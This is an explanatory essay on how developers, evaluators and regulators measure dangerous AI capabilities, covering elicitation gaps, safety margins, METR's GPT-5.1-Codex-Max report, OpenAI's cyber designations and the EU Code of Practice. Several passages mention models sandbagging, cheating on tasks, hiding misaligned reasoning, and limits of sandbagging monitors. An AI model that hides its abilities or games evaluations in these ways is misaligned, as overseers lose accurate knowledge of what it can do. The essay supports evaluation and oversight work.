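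Suppose a task has 40 steps, and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time and can't recover from an error. It completes the task about once in 7,500 runs (0.8⁴⁰), so 300 test runs would almost certainly all fail, and the tester would report an upper limit of 1% on the success rate. A new scaffold then catches half of the errors, which raises the success rate per step to 90%. The agent now completes the task in 1.5% of runs (0.9⁴⁰), which exceeds the limit that was correct for the old scaffold.

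Milestone estimates would reflect the new scaffold only if somebody repeated the test with it. They would fail completely if the scaffold let the agent skip the steps the tester had listed. The tail model would also need a new sample, because its line describes prompts like the ones already tried. For example, a line fitted before chain-of-thought prompting was introduced could not have shown the effect of that technique.

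Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga that covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. When the scaffold changed, predictions of the models' exact scores became less accurate, but the ranking of the models stayed stable. A tester may therefore be able to tell which of two models is more dangerous without knowing whether either can complete a harmful task.

The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* describes an extreme case from cybersecurity. Meta made no effort at elicitation in its benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Researchers at Google then applied basic techniques and raised the result on one class of tests from 5% to 100%. Such a large jump is less likely when the original testers have already tried the standard methods. But according to the post, the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can also be large and hard to predict, and users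 have far more total time than testers.

A tester can allow for this by making a separate estimate of the chance that a much better scaffold will appear. Suppose the existing methods have a 0.1% chance of completing a harmful task within some period. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that somebody will invent a scaffold that raises this to 5%. The overall chance is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

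About 85% of that total comes from the scaffold that doesn't exist yet. More test runs could make the 0.1% more precise, but the 10% and the 5% would still be guesses based on how often past inventions brought large gains.

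## What do developers, evaluators and regulators do when absence cannot be shown?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even though part of the risk estimate is a guess about scaffolds nobody has written yet. A developer that waited for proof that no dangerous prompt exists would never release anything. Developers therefore argue from tests that failed to find a dangerous ability, leaving some room for error, or they add safeguards in case the model has one.

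### The inability argument

An inability argument usually belongs to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It claims that a model could not give attackers dangerous help even without any safeguards. A developer would build the argument in four steps:

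1. Describe a harmful outcome, including the attacker and the target. In the main example, somebody with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to attack critical national infrastructure.
2. Identify what the attacker has to do, which here means finding a vulnerability and then exploiting it.
3. Choose a proxy test for each of these steps, such as a set of hacking puzzles. The danger mark is the score of a cybersecurity apprentice, one skill level above the attacker.
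4. Show that the testers got as much out of the model as such an attacker could.

If the scores stay below the mark, the developer concludes that the model cannot raise this attacker to an apprentice's level.

Goemans and colleagues advise testing at least the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with others. But tasks that are easy for people are not always the easiest for models. A developer under commercial pressure may also choose puzzles its model does badly on. The template treats each claim as true or false, but a developer that is 90% confident in each of five independent claims should be only 59% confident in a case that needs all five (0.9⁵).

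The fourth step is the weakest. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until they see no avoidable failures and further work brings little improvement. But further work also brings little improvement when testers have run out of ideas. Some outsiders will keep their improvements secret, and a state's hackers may fine-tune a model on a private collection of vulnerabilities. The proposed remedy for both of these problems is a more cautious danger mark, so the step that tests support least depends on the size of a safety margin.

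### How large a margin?

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of D, and the developer acts once the measured score reaches A. The safety margin is D − A. If the measured score is just below A, the model is still safe only if

elicitation gap < D − A.

A developer might set D at 80% on a set of hacking puzzles and A at 50%, which leaves a margin of 30 points. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a case where this margin would have been too small. Earlier researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% with GPT-4o on the InterCode-CTF benchmark. Petrov, Volkov and two colleagues spent five weeks on elicitation and reached 92% with the same model. The developer would have seen 40%, which is below A, and done nothing, although better elicitation could raise the score by 52 points.

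A 60-point margin would have covered this gap, but it would also have put A at 20%, where much weaker models would trigger a response. Past elicitation gaps are the best guide to a reasonable margin, but only a rough one, because they have ranged from almost nothing for some coding agents to nearly the whole scale.

### What METR concluded about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR used a margin in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR asked whether this model, or models OpenAI might build in the following six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or acquire and defend the resources needed to run without human control.

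The 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes came from attempts of up to 32 million tokens, the largest budget METR had used, though tokens beyond 5 million added little. METR then looked for ways it might have underestimated the model. Without seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. When METR also counted runs where the model had cheated, it rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes. OpenAI's own Codex scaffold gave a horizon of less than an hour.

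To project the time horizons of future models, METR resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates. It assumed that OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR used 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. It considered even 20 hours too short for either danger, partly because agents had done worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Since 20 hours is more than seven times the measured horizon, this margin would also cover a fairly large elicitation gap in the model METR tested.

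The forecast covered only OpenAI's models, and GPT-5.2's horizon of about 6 hours fell well within it. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in spring 2026. A margin that looks generous can therefore nearly disappear within months, although in this case the model that came close to the limit was from a different company.

METR also relied on OpenAI's statements that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

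METR could run only limited checks of its own for sandbagging. A monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples in earlier tests flagged seven runs, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. So METR had good evidence of what the model did in METR's scaffold, but much weaker evidence that nobody at OpenAI knew how to make it do more.

### Acting as if the model were dangerous

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal system for classifying dangerous abilities, allows another response. A model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI judged both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, very capable but not High.

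On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications in a sandbox, and multi-step operations in a simulated network. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated network has no defenders who might interrupt an attack. But it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied the safeguards for High models.

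Some of the measured changes were small. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which the web-application test is meant to measure. It scored 87% on that test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three runs out of 102 (34 challenges, three runs each).

This kind of precaution prevents only one type of mistake. A model that passes the tests but lacks the real ability gets some unnecessary safeguards. But OpenAI requires a pass on all three tests, so poor elicitation on any one of them could keep a dangerous model below High. The earlier "not High" decisions were in effect inability arguments and had the same weakness. A precautionary designation is also easy to mistake for a finding. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High, while the company said in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence that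 the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra, a model it had not yet released, and was applying the designation as a precaution. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September. By the company's account, Astra can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without a human directing the individual steps. OpenAI adds the condition "with the right tools and access", so the designation covers the model together with a suitable scaffold.

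Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the release's protections as significantly stronger. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists measures including stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model. The 22 and 29 September entries in OpenAI's change log for Astra's system card (2026) concern alignment tests and a new agent product, not the cyber level. Because OpenAI has accepted that the ability exists, its case for public release now depends on the safeguards.

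### What the EU's Code requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that companies can follow to show compliance. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

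That chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Signatories must use methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The examples are changes to run-time compute, rate limits, scaffolds and tools, along with fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, signatories must match

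- the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and
- the scaffolds and tools that they expect users to have, including ones already in use with similar models where the company knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use.

Testers must also have adequate time, staff and computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most risks and methods. METR had about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It collected its main results after OpenAI reported a possible bug on 12 November, and shared a preliminary report on 14 November.

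A signatory may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable with a safety margin. The Code does not specify the size of that margin, but it requires the signatory to consider under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and improvements in capability after the test. Companies must also tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples could help an inspector notice a fault like the missing reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol's first ARC-AGI-3 runs.

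These rules compare a company's effort with the best known methods and with particular attackers, much as Redwood Research's bounding adversary does, so a company can comply without claiming that no dangerous prompt exists. The rules are therefore weak against methods that nobody knows yet, which only the safety margin can cover.

### Do companies test weaker versions than outsiders could build?

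A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate risk because they don't test versions trained specially for a dangerous task. By this account, only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and public reports gave limited evidence that it was following through. One commenter, who worked on early dangerous-capability tests in 2022, wrote that colleagues at the time expected such fine-tuning to become routine, but that it still had not almost three years later.

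Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist at release, because outsiders have not yet built the best scaffolds for it. The essay's author largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test those either. A company cannot be blamed for not testing scaffolds that do not exist yet, but failing to test a stronger version it already has is much harder to defend.

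Some evidence supports the broader criticism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal more hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured. By contrast, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider's promise to use fine-tuning, multi-agent scaffolds and prompt optimisation, with resources scaled to those of the relevant attackers. The reviewers scored this 75%, and wanted to know what resources the provider assumed attackers had and how much computation it spent on fine-tuning. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the EU's rules, also records flexible token limits in cyber tests.

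OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, which is a clear example of the testing the critics want. Skipping such a test matters less for a hosted model without a fine-tuning service, because customers cannot retrain it.

### What developers can learn and do after release

A company that hosts its model can see how people use it, including scaffolds its own testers never thought of. This let Anthropic discover that a group was using Claude Code for espionage. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer would have had no record of the requests.

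Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack, since nobody can write a proxy test for an attack they haven't imagined. They want a developer to revise its safety case when monitoring reveals a new risk, and to have an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. They point out that harm may come faster than monitors can react, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

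Developers that host their models can also respond in milder ways. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors check GPT-5.3-Codex use for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. An attacker's scaffold then runs on the weaker model, while other customers keep the stronger one. The monitors still have to detect the attack, and attackers may misrepresent their purpose, as the espionage group did.

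The Code also lets companies withdraw or recall a model when its risk becomes unacceptable, but they cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Monitoring could still warn defenders of a new scaffold for a downloaded model, even if the developer could not stop anyone from using it. The methods the Code suggests include searching software repositories, public forums and known malware.

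The Code also covers retesting. Companies must update their reports when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their safety justification no longer holds, for example because of new tools, more run-time compute or much better evaluation methods. They must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and tools have not changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. An older model therefore leaves the six-month schedule once a newer one replaces it as the company's most capable, even if people keep improving scaffolds for it. The general duty to update still applies, but it depends on someone noticing the improvement.

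### Paying outsiders to find the best scaffold

One way to discover what a model can be made to do is to hold a contest. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, opened two hacking competitions to AI agents. The first gave agents 48 hours to solve 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering puzzles, with a prize pool of $7,500. The second was more varied, with 62 challenges, most of which required agents to interact with other machines.

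| Agent | Work on the scaffold | First contest (of 20) | Second contest (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | about 500 hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours | 19 | did not enter |
| Palisade's Claude Code | standard product with a special prompt | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | earlier research agent | 14 | 2 |

Palisade had chosen the first set of puzzles so that React&Plan would solve about half, but four of the seven agents solved 19, and the best ranked in the top 5% of about 400 teams. The result is also direct evidence of how easily a capable scaffold can be found, because one participant took 17 hours to match a scaffold that had taken about 500 hours.

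The second contest gives a better reason to ask outsiders. Palisade's own agents solved at most five challenges because their scaffold was not designed to interact with external machines. CAI, an existing AI agent, solved 20 and finished in the top 10% of more than 8,000 teams. If Palisade had tested only its own agents, it would have reported that AI agents could solve at most a quarter as many challenges as CAI did. But entrants could use different models, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from scaffolds alone.

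Petrov and Volkov propose regular bounties for elicitation, which could be cheap because organisers already hold hundreds of hacking contests a year. But people with good methods may not enter. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, although another company asked to join. Attackers have even less reason to show what they can do for a share of $7,500 in prize money.
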